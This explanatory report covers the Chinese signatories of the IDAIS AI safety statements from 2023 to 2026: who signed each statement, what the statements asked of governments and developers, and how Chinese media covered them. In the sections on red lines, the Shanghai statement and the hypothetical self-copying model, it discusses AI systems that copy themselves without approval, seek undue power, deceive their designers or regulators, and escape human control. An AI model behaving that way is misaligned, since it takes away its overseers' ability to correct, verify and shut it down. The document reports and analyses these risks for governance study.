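# Chinese signatories of the International Dialogues on AI Safety statements, 2023–2025, and how China received them

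## What are the IDAIS dialogues, and who from China signed each statement?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are private meetings where scientists and policy experts from China, North America, Europe and elsewhere discuss the most severe risks from artificial intelligence and then sign a joint statement. Four people convened the first meeting, in October 2023: Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Zhang is a former president of Baidu, the Chinese search company. Later meetings took place in Beijing (March 2024), Venice (September 2024), Shanghai (July 2025) and London (April 2026).

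The research non-profit FAR.AI organised the first meeting together with Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, according to FAR.AI's report, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, so the organisers call the meeting "IDAIS-Oxford". The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, now runs the series. It takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to FAR.AI's page on the series, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The Forum held the Venice meeting with the Berggruen Institute, and the Shanghai meeting with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. For the Beijing meeting, FAR.AI's page lists the venue, the Aman Summer Palace, but no host.

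The IDAIS meetings are Track II dialogues, in which non-officials from different countries discuss matters that governments also negotiate. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a comparable series, in which former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry talk off the record and then publish what they agree on. IDAIS works in much the same way but includes more scientists. The line between official and unofficial is not always clear. An executive of Singapore's Infocomm and Media Development Authority, a government agency, signed in Venice, and two employees of a Chinese ministry's think tank signed in Shanghai.

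### The China-based signatories

A signatory counts as China-based if their listed post is at an institution or company in mainland China, whatever their nationality. Two inclusions are judgement calls. The organisers' lists give no post for Fu Ying, but she counts because she is a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Brian Tse counts because he runs Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Including him raises the Shanghai total from 14 to 15.

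The posts listed for the Ditchley signatories come from the original press release, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Those for the other three meetings come from a mirror copy of the organisers' page, International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The organisers have since updated some biographies. For example, their page lists Gillian Hadfield under the 2023 meeting as holding a chair at Johns Hopkins, but the 2023 release has her at the University of Toronto. A few of the posts listed for the later meetings may therefore be ones the signatories took up after signing.

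| Name | Post at the time, as listed | Ditchley 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao (姚期智) | Dean, Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, Tsinghua; later also dean of its College of AI | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Ya-Qin Zhang (张亚勤) | Chair professor and dean, Institute for AI Industry Research, Tsinghua | ✓ | ✓ | disputed | ✓ |
| Zeng Yi (曾毅) | Professor and laboratory director, Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences; later listed as director of the Academy's AI ethics and governance centre | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
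| HongJiang Zhang (张宏江) | Chairman, later "founding chairman", Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Fu Ying (傅莹) | None listed; former vice foreign minister | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Xue Lan (薛澜) | Dean, Schwarzman College, and director, Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远) | Director, BAAI | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Yang Yaodong (杨耀东) | Assistant professor, Peking University | | ✓ | ✓ | |
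| Tian Tian (田天) | Chief executive, RealAI | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) | Chairman, BAAI; professor, Peking University | | ✓ | | |
| Zhang Peng (张鹏) | Founder and chief executive, Zhipu AI | | ✓ | | |
| Li Hang (李航) | Head of research, ByteDance | | ✓ | | |
| Tian Suning (田溯宁) | Chairman, China Broadband Capital and AsiaInfo | | ✓ | | |
| He Tianxing (贺天行) | Assistant professor, Tsinghua; Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | | | ✓ | ✓ |
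| Lu Chaochao (陆超超) | Research scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Tang Jie (唐杰) | Chief scientist, Zhipu AI; professor, Tsinghua | | | ✓ | |
| Yang Chao (杨超) | Research scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory | | | ✓ | |
| Xu Wei (徐葳) | Professor and vice dean, Tsinghua; Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | | | | ✓ |
| Zhu Yibo (朱亦博) | Co-founder, StepFun | | | | ✓ |
| Wei Kai (魏凯) | Director, AI institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | | | | ✓ |
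| Hu Naying (呼娜英) | Senior business executive, AI institute of CAICT | | | | ✓ |
| Gao Qiqi (高奇琦) | Professor of international relations, Fudan University | | | | ✓ |
| Pan Xudong (潘旭东) | Associate professor, Fudan University | | | | ✓ |
| Fu Jie (付杰) | Research scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory | | | | ✓ |
| Brian Tse (谢旻希) | Founder and chief executive, Concordia AI | | | | ✓ |
| **Total** | | **4** | **13** | **11 or 12** | **15** |

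The count excludes three Chinese or Chinese-born signatories who work abroad. Xin Chen, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, signed at Ditchley, Venice and Shanghai. Yang-Hui He of the London Institute signed only at Ditchley. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed at Ditchley and Beijing, and possibly at Venice.

### Where the lists disagree

The Ditchley count is reliable. The Center for Human-Compatible AI published 19 names on 31 October 2023, and the organisers list the same 19 today. The Beijing count is nearly as reliable. FAR.AI's page tags each person with the statements they signed, and the tags give the same 13 China-based names as the organisers' list. However, both pages contain the same stray error message from a browser extension in the entry for Tian Suning, so they evidently come from one original, and their agreement is weaker confirmation than a match between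 independent lists would be.

It is unclear whether Ya-Qin Zhang signed the Venice statement. He is not on the IDAIS list for Venice, but FAR.AI tags him as a signatory in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. He certainly attended, since the organisers' account includes him among the scientists who convened in Venice, and a photo caption in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* places him at the meeting. FAR.AI also quoted him praising the series in its news report on Venice, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Futurism described him as a signatory, though its reporter could easily have taken that from the organisers' publicity.

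None of this proves that Zhang signed, and FAR.AI's tags contain mistakes. They show Conor McGurk as a signatory at Ditchley and Beijing, but he is on neither list. Like Zhang, Dawn Song is tagged as a signatory for Venice but isn't on the list. It seems likely that Zhang signed, since he was a convener, was present and spoke warmly of the statements afterwards. But the tags aren't reliable enough to confirm it, so the total stays at "11 or 12".

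FAR.AI has tagged only Fu Ying among the people who signed in Shanghai, so the organisers' list is the only source for the 15 names. However, the *Special Edition* of Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, confirms that leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed the "Shanghai Consensus" on the sidelines of the World AI Conference (WAIC), the city's annual government-backed conference.

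Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is the most notable absence from the Shanghai list of signatories. The organisers describe him as a prominent attendee, and his laboratory co-hosted the event. At Ditchley, too, only some of the more than 20 experts who took part signed, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research. In Beijing, the scientists met a group of officials and chief executives on the second day, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI, as FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Lee is not on the Beijing list of signatories. Phrases such as "Chinese AI leaders at the dialogue" can therefore include people who did not sign the statement.

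The organisers now date the Ditchley meeting to 31 October 2023, the day the press release came out. The Tsinghua institute gives 18–20 October, which fits the release's description of the meeting as "earlier this month". The institute also calls HongJiang Zhang an adviser to BAAI, while the Berkeley release lists him as BAAI's chairman. The table uses the title in the release, though the release is not clearly the better source for a Chinese institute's internal titles.

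### How the group changed

The four Chinese signatories at Ditchley, about a fifth of the total, all led research institutes or laboratories. Five months later in Beijing, 13 of the 24 signatories were based in China, the only time China-based signatories have been a majority, and they came from a much wider range of backgrounds. The Beijing statement proposed red lines for AI development, and its signatories included Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance, whose companies build large models. Tian Tian of RealAI and the investor Tian Suning also came from business. Three signatories were from BAAI. Xue Lan and Fu Ying, who come from public policy and diplomacy, signed for the first time.

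Of the companies represented among the Beijing signatories, only Zhipu returned in Venice, where its chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed instead of its chief executive. Three younger researchers signed for the first time: Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and He Tianxing of Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Of the 31 people on the organisers' list, 11 were China-based signatories and five were staff members of the Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI.

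The list of Chinese signatories changed most in Shanghai. Eight of the 15 had never signed before, and five of the 15 held posts at one of the two host institutes. Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the Chinese large-model developer StepFun, signed. No one from ByteDance, Zhipu or BAAI did.

Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT are probably the most interesting newcomers, because CAICT is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. No other China-based signatory had a listed post so close to a ministry. Wei has since moved further into official standard-setting. In March 2026, AI Safety in China reported, China's main standards body for AI safety, TC260, set up a working group on the subject with Zhou Bowen as chair and Wei as a vice-chair. That was eight months after the Shanghai meeting, and the appointment does not show in what capacity Wei signed.

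The four statements have 25 different China-based signatories, 14 of whom signed only once. Only Yao certainly signed all four, though Ya-Qin Zhang also did if he signed in Venice. Xue Lan and Fu Ying have signed every statement from Beijing onward. Zeng Yi and HongJiang Zhang signed the first three but not the Shanghai statement. Wang Zhongyuan and Yang Yaodong signed in Beijing and Venice but not in Shanghai. Tian Tian did not sign in Venice but signed again in Shanghai. The lists do not show whether people missing from a statement declined to sign, did not attend or were not invited.

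No signatory of the four statements was listed as holding a post at Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, all large Chinese developers.

### Four of the regular signatories

Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng matter more than their four lines in the table suggest, because each has some connection to the Chinese state.

Andrew Yao is China's only Turing Award winner and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (Jin, 2025, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank whose president signed the Venice statement, counts him among the well-connected experts who lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). CnAISDA is a network of institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government.

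Xue Lan is a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University. The Carnegie Endowment describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. In April 2026 he spoke on existential risk from AI at a Capitol Hill meeting chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, according to *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance.

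Fu Ying is a career diplomat and former vice minister of foreign affairs. She plays a leading role in CnAISDA alongside Yao and Xue.

Zeng Yi works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution. For the Beijing and Venice dialogues, the organisers list him as a member of the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), places him in CnAISDA's leadership too. MIRI is an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI.

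### London, April 2026

The Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang both signed the resulting statement, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences' *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The statement is much more about people misusing AI than about loss of control over AI systems, which it mentions only briefly, among the wider risks for which the cyber threat should serve as a warning. The signatories warned that, on current trends, non-state actors with very little capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. They gave the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordinating prevention.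 They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing before deployment and a delayed release, and to write these into a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary promises alone. On biology, they asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. They also asked developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can't be recalled after release, to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full text in English and in an official Chinese translation. The English version puts trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, while the Chinese version puts the figures at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

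## What did the four statements ask for, and did they bind anyone?

The four statements bound no one. They consist almost entirely of requests, mostly to governments, and the signatories promised very little themselves. The requests became more detailed over time. At Ditchley the signatories asked for red lines, which are behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should have, whoever builds it. In Beijing they named five, and in Venice they worked out how a regulator could check that developers don't cross them. The Shanghai requests were similar, but by then the signatories thought some existing systems were already undermining their makers' control.

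### Ditchley: registration, audits and shutdown

The Ditchley signatories feared both misuse and loss of control, when people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. In the text published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, they warned that users could easily get around the safety filters of the time. They thought that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw a serious risk that future systems could escape human control.

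The signatories wanted governments to require anyone who created, sold or used a model above a certain level of capability to register it. The requirement would also cover open-source copies and derivatives, so a company that downloaded a powerful open model and adapted it would have to register too. The signatories didn't specify how to measure capability or where to set the threshold.

Governments would also monitor large data centres, track AI incidents, and require independent audits of frontier developers' information security and model safety. Developers would hand over their risk assessments and their predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. The predictions could be especially useful because a regulator could compare them with the results to see how well a developer understood its own model.

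The statement called for the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies. Developers would have to convince regulators before release that a system would not cross the lines, and for the most advanced models, during training as well. Stuart Russell said more bluntly in the press release that developers who can't show that their approach is safe "cannot build or deploy their systems". But the statement gave no examples of red lines, so no regulator could have applied this part as written.

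Finally, the signatories called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

### Beijing: five red lines

The missing list came five months later, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

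| Red line | What the signatories wanted to rule out |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", whether it makes exact copies or creates new systems "of similar or greater abilities" |
| Power seeking | A system that takes "actions to unduly increase its power and influence" |
| Assisting weapon development | Systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or that "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention" |
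| Cyberattacks | A system able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" |
| Deception | A system able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross "any of the preceding red lines" |

A model crosses the deception line only if it can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about any of the other four: replication, power seeking, weapons or cyberattacks. A model that lies to a customer, or cheats on a programming test and hides it, doesn't cross it. The line is this narrow for a good reason. Developers and regulators would rely on tests to find out whether a model can copy itself or carry out a cyberattack, and a model that could hide those abilities would pass.

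A system crosses the lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception merely by having the ability, but it crosses the line on power seeking only if it acts. A regulator could therefore test for most of the lines before release but might learn about power seeking only by watching how a system behaves.

To enforce the lines, the signatories again wanted domestic registration, this time for training runs as well as models, above thresholds of either computing power or capability. Governments would then know about the most advanced models in their territory and be able to stop dangerous ones from spreading. More boldly, the signatories proposed that countries adopt rules meeting a common global standard, that international auditors check those rules, and that access to global markets depend on the result. Because the auditors would judge a country's regulations, a careful company could lose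 foreign customers if its government was lax. The plan would also need the large markets to shut each other out if necessary, and the signatories named no body that could make them do so. They did want new multilateral institutions with enforcement powers to govern the development of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

They repeated the request for one third of spending, now as a share of the AI research budgets of both developers and government funders.

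### Venice: thresholds, safety cases and verification

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) is much longer than the first two texts, and most of the extra length concerns institutions. A global public good benefits all countries, but none can supply it well alone. If AI safety is one, countries have a reason to pay for it together even while they compete over AI capabilities. The signatories wanted states to treat safety as an area of cooperation separate from that competition.

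They proposed emergency preparedness agreements first. Each state would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. The body would ensure that states adopted at least model registration, disclosure, and tripwires (warning signs, agreed in advance, that trigger a response). The authorities would also draw up a global contingency plan for severe incidents. In time, the body could set standards for verification, with market access again as the incentive.

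Under the second proposal, a safety assurance framework, developers would show that their systems will not cross the Beijing red lines. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. The signatories wanted a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, as in other safety-critical engineering fields, and they thought testing alone was too crude for this. Auditors would get access to the developer's staff, systems and records, and states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release. Monitoring would continue afterwards, with automatic checks that could shut a model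 down if someone ran it in conditions the safety case did not cover.

These measures depend on countries being able to believe each other's claims, so the signatories also asked for independent research on verification, including audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips, with methods that protect confidential information. States, philanthropists and companies would pay for it through new funds, which should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. The Venice text does not include the figure of one third.

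The signatories wrote only that the international community "should consider" these three processes. Their most far-reaching request was for an international regime that would, in the longer term, prevent anyone from developing models that could pose global catastrophic risks.

### Shanghai: a risk already present

The Shanghai Consensus of July 2025 makes three requests, according to IDAIS's summary. Developers should have to monitor advanced models before and after release, and carry out rigorous safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The international community should set "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, instead of adding safeguards to a finished model.

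Little of that was new, but the signatories' view of present systems had changed. They wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control. "Propensity" is the stronger word because it means that the systems tend to do this, not merely that they could. The newsletter AI Safety in China pointed out that the earlier statements had placed such risks largely in the future, though it is not neutral here, since its publisher's chief executive signed the statement. A later appeal to governments, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, similarly claims that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively.

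In the statement, the signatories cited growing evidence that advanced future AI systems may deceive people and escape control, but they did not claim that people had already lost control of an AI system.

### If a model could copy itself

Suppose that a developer tests a new frontier model before release and finds that it can copy itself to another computer without anyone's approval.

Under the Ditchley recommendations, if the government had made self-copying a red line, the developer would have to shut down the model and all its copies immediately. If not, the developer would still have to give the authorities a full risk assessment, which should include the finding.

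Under the Beijing standard, the model has already crossed the line, even if it has never copied itself outside the test. The standard also requires human approval "and assistance", so a model that got permission and then copied itself unaided would seem to break the rule too. The Beijing text has no shutdown clause like Ditchley's, but the developer would have to demonstrate convincingly that its model will not cross the line, which it could not do here. The government should also have the means to stop distribution. A government whose rules allowed the release could fail the international audit and cause its companies to lose access to foreign markets.

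Under the Venice framework, the developer should have had an earlier warning, perhaps when the model could do some of the steps but not all. The developer would have needed a safety case from then on. Now it would presumably have to remove the ability to satisfy its national authority, and disclosure and incident reporting could alert authorities in other countries.

The Shanghai requests would add outside verification, so that other countries would not have to take the developer's word for the repair. They would also push designers to build models without the ability in the first place. The organisers' summary does not mention a duty to shut the model down.

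Researchers have tested real systems for the ability to self-replicate. Cuthbertson (2025), in *AI crosses 'red line' after learning to replicate itself*, described a positive result from the Shanghai signatory Pan Xudong's group at Fudan University. AI Safety in China reported that the Shanghai AI Laboratory later assessed 18 models for risks that included self-replication.

### Who promised what?

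Even where developers would do the work, as with audits, the signatories usually wanted a state to require it. They addressed developers directly on fewer points, chiefly the share of spending on safety and the burden of proving that a system will not cross a red line. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reprints the IDAIS statements from Beijing and Venice and classes both as applying mainly to government. It also labels them "enacted", but the body that "enacted" them was IDAIS itself, and the label gives them no legal force.

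The signatories made one promise of their own. In Beijing they wrote of their red lines that "we will build on this list" at future dialogues. They kept it only in part. In Venice they added early-warning thresholds but no sixth red line, and the organisers' summary of Shanghai mentions no new one either. Elsewhere in the Beijing text, "we" means governments or humanity in general. The "we" in "we should immediately implement domestic registration" can't mean the signatories, since professors and chief executives can't set up a national register.

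Signing didn't commit anyone's employer either. The lists give people's posts, but nothing in the Ditchley, Beijing or Venice texts indicates that they signed for their institutions, and the texts set no deadlines or reporting duties for those institutions. The clearest case is Zhang Peng, who as chief executive of Zhipu AI could have promised a third of the company's research budget, but signed a call for AI developers in general to spend that much. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, did not commit Anthropic, and the two CAICT employees who signed in Shanghai did not commit their ministry. Critics can still compare Zhang's signature with Zhipu's spending, which may put some pressure on the company. Chinese companies did make promises in their own names in a separate set of voluntary commitments, first released in December 2024.

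### The Chinese and English versions

The Chinese text of the Venice statement appears in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). The Chinese and English versions of the Ditchley and Venice statements make the same requests, but the strength of the wording differs at several points.

| Statement | English | Chinese | Literal meaning of the Chinese |
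|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley | AI safety is "a global public good" | 全球的共同利益 | a common interest of the world |
| Ditchley | AI "may pose an existential risk" | 将……构成生存性风险 | will pose a risk to survival |
| Ditchley | developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" | 必须向监管机构证明……以获得监管机构的批准 | must prove to regulators, to obtain their approval |
| Venice | "global public good" | 全球公共产品 | global public good |
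| Venice | many experts expect very advanced AI "imminently" | 更快 | sooner |
| Venice | states can have methods "mutually enforced" | 相互监督 | supervise each other |

The change in the first phrase matters because "common interest" drops the economic argument. Countries can share an interest in something without needing to fund it jointly. The standard Chinese term for a global public good, 全球公共产品, implies that joint funding is needed. The Ditchley text calls for public and private investment in the same sentence, so Chinese readers still got the practical point.

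The Chinese version of the Ditchley statement is firmer than the English on existential risk, changing "may" to "will", though the sentence still begins with "we believe". It also comes closer to a licensing system, because it requires developers to obtain the regulator's approval. In the Venice examples, the Chinese is milder than the English. Both versions of the Venice statement refer to catastrophic risks and neither uses the word "existential", so the translators did not remove it for a Chinese audience. Six months earlier, the Beijing signatories had warned in English of "catastrophic or even existential risks".

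Translation is the most likely cause of these differences, since Tsinghua AIR labels the English text as the original on its pages for both the Ditchley and Venice statements. The differences are therefore weak evidence of political motives. The organisers' own page also has a second Chinese translation of the Ditchley statement's opening sentence, in which the risks are "unacceptable" (不可接受) rather than "intolerable" (不可容忍), the word used in the 2023 release.

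### Are the red lines too vague to enforce?

Several of the Beijing red lines depend on words that the signatories left undefined, such as "undue" for a system's gain in power and "substantial" for help with designing a weapon. A developer could dispute either word for years while its model stayed on the market. People who favour red lines also accept that the lines should be clear enough to enforce. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) gives three characteristics that lines need to be effective and enforceable, and *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, on the OECD's AI policy site, argues for "clear and enforceable" lines against specific uses and behaviours.

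The signatories acknowledged that their red lines were not ready for use. In Beijing they wanted researchers to turn the lines into tests before any system had a meaningful risk of crossing them. They put the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. In Venice they conceded that scientists still needed to reach more agreement on risks and red lines, and added the early-warning thresholds. The thresholds are a reasonable way to deal with vague words. A regulator doesn't have to decide exactly where "substantial" begins if it can choose a measurable level safely below that point and require a safety case from there.

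This works better for some red lines than for others. Testers can check whether a model can copy itself, and a government could define "serious financial losses" as a specific sum. For weapons, researchers can compare what people achieve with and without a model. The London statement, reprinted by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, refers to controlled studies of this kind in virology, which found that AI systems gave people substantial help with laboratory protocols beyond what the internet alone provided. Power seeking is much harder to measure. An AI agent gains power legitimately when its owner gives it a larger budget, and whether a gain is "undue" depends on what the owner wanted and what others would accept. The signatories proposed no way to measure that, so the objection still applies to this line.

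Placing the burden of proof on developers means that doubt counts against them, but somebody still has to decide how much proof is enough. The Venice signatories wanted a safety case that would convince the scientific community, but gave no procedure for cases where scientists disagree.

In April 2026, the London signatories wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and that they outperformed experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to designing pathogens. Those abilities come close to the Beijing red lines on cyberattacks and weapons. But the London statement doesn't mention red lines or whether a system has crossed one, and two years after the Beijing meeting, its signatories were still asking for thresholds.

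## How did Chinese media and experts present the statements?

The signatories' own institutes gave the fullest Chinese accounts of the IDAIS statements, publishing complete texts that included the warnings about loss of control. Commercial media covered the Shanghai Consensus mostly because the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had signed it, and reported very little of its content. Searches in Chinese found little about IDAIS in central state media such as Xinhua, People's Daily and CCTV, but they may have missed some coverage, because much Chinese news circulates on WeChat and in apps that search engines cover badly.

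### The signatories' own institutes

Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, which Ya-Qin Zhang headed, published the full Ditchley statement online in Chinese, followed by the English. The Chinese text included the warnings about existential risk and that AI might escape human control. The institute's introduction listed eight signatories and their honours: Bengio first, then all four China-based signatories, then Stuart Russell and two other scientists working in America. Chinese readers would have taken the statement for an appeal by eminent Chinese scientists and their foreign colleagues rather than a Western campaign.

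The biggest gap in Chinese coverage is the Beijing statement. Searches turned up no Chinese press report on it, even though most of its signatories were based in China and, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the Beijing Academy of AI helped to host the meeting. The Chinese text of the Venice statement mentions the Beijing red lines but doesn't list them.

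Ten days after the Venice meeting, Tsinghua AIR publicised the statement by reposting an article from the organisers' own WeChat account, with the full text in both languages. The article repeated the statement's warning that misuse or loss of control could be catastrophic for all humanity. Like the statement, it didn't mention extinction. It also said that Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined the discussions remotely, which the list of signatories doesn't show. The organisers planned to send the statement to policymakers in several countries.

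The same pattern held for the London meeting in 2026. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research reported on it on 27 May, and the university's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, which Yao heads, followed a week later. By then the meeting had been over for more than five weeks, which suggests that neither institute considered it urgent news.

### Commercial and technology media

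Hinton visited China in July 2025, apparently for the first time, and technology media covered his WAIC speech at length. Their reports mentioned the Shanghai Consensus in a sentence or so.

Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025) described the Consensus as "a pledge to collaborate on mitigating AI risks", which is misleading because the signatories were mainly asking governments and developers to act. TMTPost's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Raises Alarm on AI Takeover Risks* mentioned the Consensus only as a sign of Hinton's commitment to global governance and left out all of its requests.

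Both outlets reported Hinton's warnings about the worst outcomes. TMTPost gave his estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would contribute to human extinction within 30 years. Pandaily reported his comparison of AI to a tiger cub that may kill its owner when it grows up, and added that Chinese reporters had summed this up with an old idiom about raising a tiger and inviting disaster. But both presented these dangers as the opinion of one famous foreigner, and neither mentioned that 15 people based in China had just signed a warning that AI might deceive people and escape their control.

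Technology media would print a long safety document when they thought it mattered. *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (Wang, 2025), an article on the technology site IT Home, reproduced the Chinese AI industry's new safety commitments in full in two languages. Those commitments came from named companies and a ministry think tank backed them, so they were probably of more practical interest to the site's readers than the dialogues' statements.

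### Yicai's "first global call"

Jin interviewed Andrew Yao for Yicai, a Shanghai business news outlet, which published the interview on 28 July 2025, the last day of WAIC. Jin wrote that the Shanghai Consensus "made the first global call" for governments and researchers to keep AI under human control and aligned with human values.

Both parts of Jin's description also fit the Ditchley statement, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI had announced 21 months earlier as a joint call for global cooperation, so the later statement was not the first. The Ditchley signatories wrote that advanced systems must be aligned with their designers' intent and with appropriate norms and values, and that people must have sufficient control over them. Yao had signed that statement too. Jin may have meant the first such call from Shanghai, but that qualification isn't in the article.

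Jin also wrote that the Consensus was "formulated during the WAIC", but according to AI Safety in China, the dialogue ran from 22 to 25 July and WAIC opened on the 26th. Pandaily and TMTPost got the order right. Jin's timing is off by only a few days, but the error presents the work of a privately run dialogue as a product of Shanghai's government-backed conference.

That fits the rest of the article. Just before the passage on the Consensus, Yao credits Shanghai with the right timing, location and people, which echoes a classical Chinese formula for success. He thought the city could become one of the world's most important hubs for AI safety governance. The "first global call" comes straight after this, so it reads like proof that Shanghai already was one. Yao had a stake in the city's reputation because his Shanghai institute co-hosted the dialogue. Jin mentioned that Yao was born in Shanghai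 but not that his institute was a co-host.

Jin's article leaves out the red lines, the other signatories and the warning about present systems, and it doesn't mention extinction. Loss of control comes up in Yao's own remarks. He pointed out that AI, unlike traditional algorithm design, has no theoretical guarantees, and that several experts expect people to struggle to control systems smarter than themselves.

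Censorship is unlikely to explain these omissions, since Yicai ran the headline *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* on the same day (Jin and Qian, 2025). Local pride explains the interview better.

### Shanghai outlets and central state media

Shanghai's own channels also gave WAIC more prominence than the dialogue. Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary, met Hinton on 24 July 2025, the third day of the dialogue. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) introduced Hinton and the other visitors as experts attending the conference.

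A year earlier, Wenhui Daily (2024), a Shanghai newspaper, had reported on a WAIC forum about governing frontier AI. The reporter wrote that countries needed practical cooperation to prevent "extreme risks" (极端风险) from AI's rapid development. The discussion then turned to more ordinary concerns, including data security and the AI laws that roughly 33 countries and regions had passed. So the phrase "extreme risks" was acceptable in the city's press four months after the Beijing statement.

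Central media know the signatories. After Xi Jinping spoke at WAIC in July 2026, Xinhua reporters collected reactions for China Youth Daily's *促进共同繁荣 维护共同安全* (2026). Xue Lan, introduced as the head of a Tsinghua institute, called AI an increasingly obvious double-edged sword and praised Xi for setting the direction. Zeng Yi, introduced as a United Nations expert, welcomed the idea of drawing AI's values from many cultures. The reporters also included Xi's remark that measures against loss of control must keep up with the technology. Central media could therefore quote the signatories and report on loss of control. But the reporters wanted views on the president's speech, and a private dialogue run by a foreign non-profit was a less natural subject for them.

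China Daily's *Global efforts on AI governance stressed* (2025) reported that experts at WAIC had "reached a consensus" on working together. This seems to mean general agreement at the conference, not the IDAIS text known as the Shanghai Consensus.

By late 2026 one of the signatories' central ideas had appeared in the Chinese business press, though it may not have come from them. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argued that the official talks between China and the United States should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. The IDAIS signatories had been making requests about this since Ditchley.

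### Concordia AI's reading

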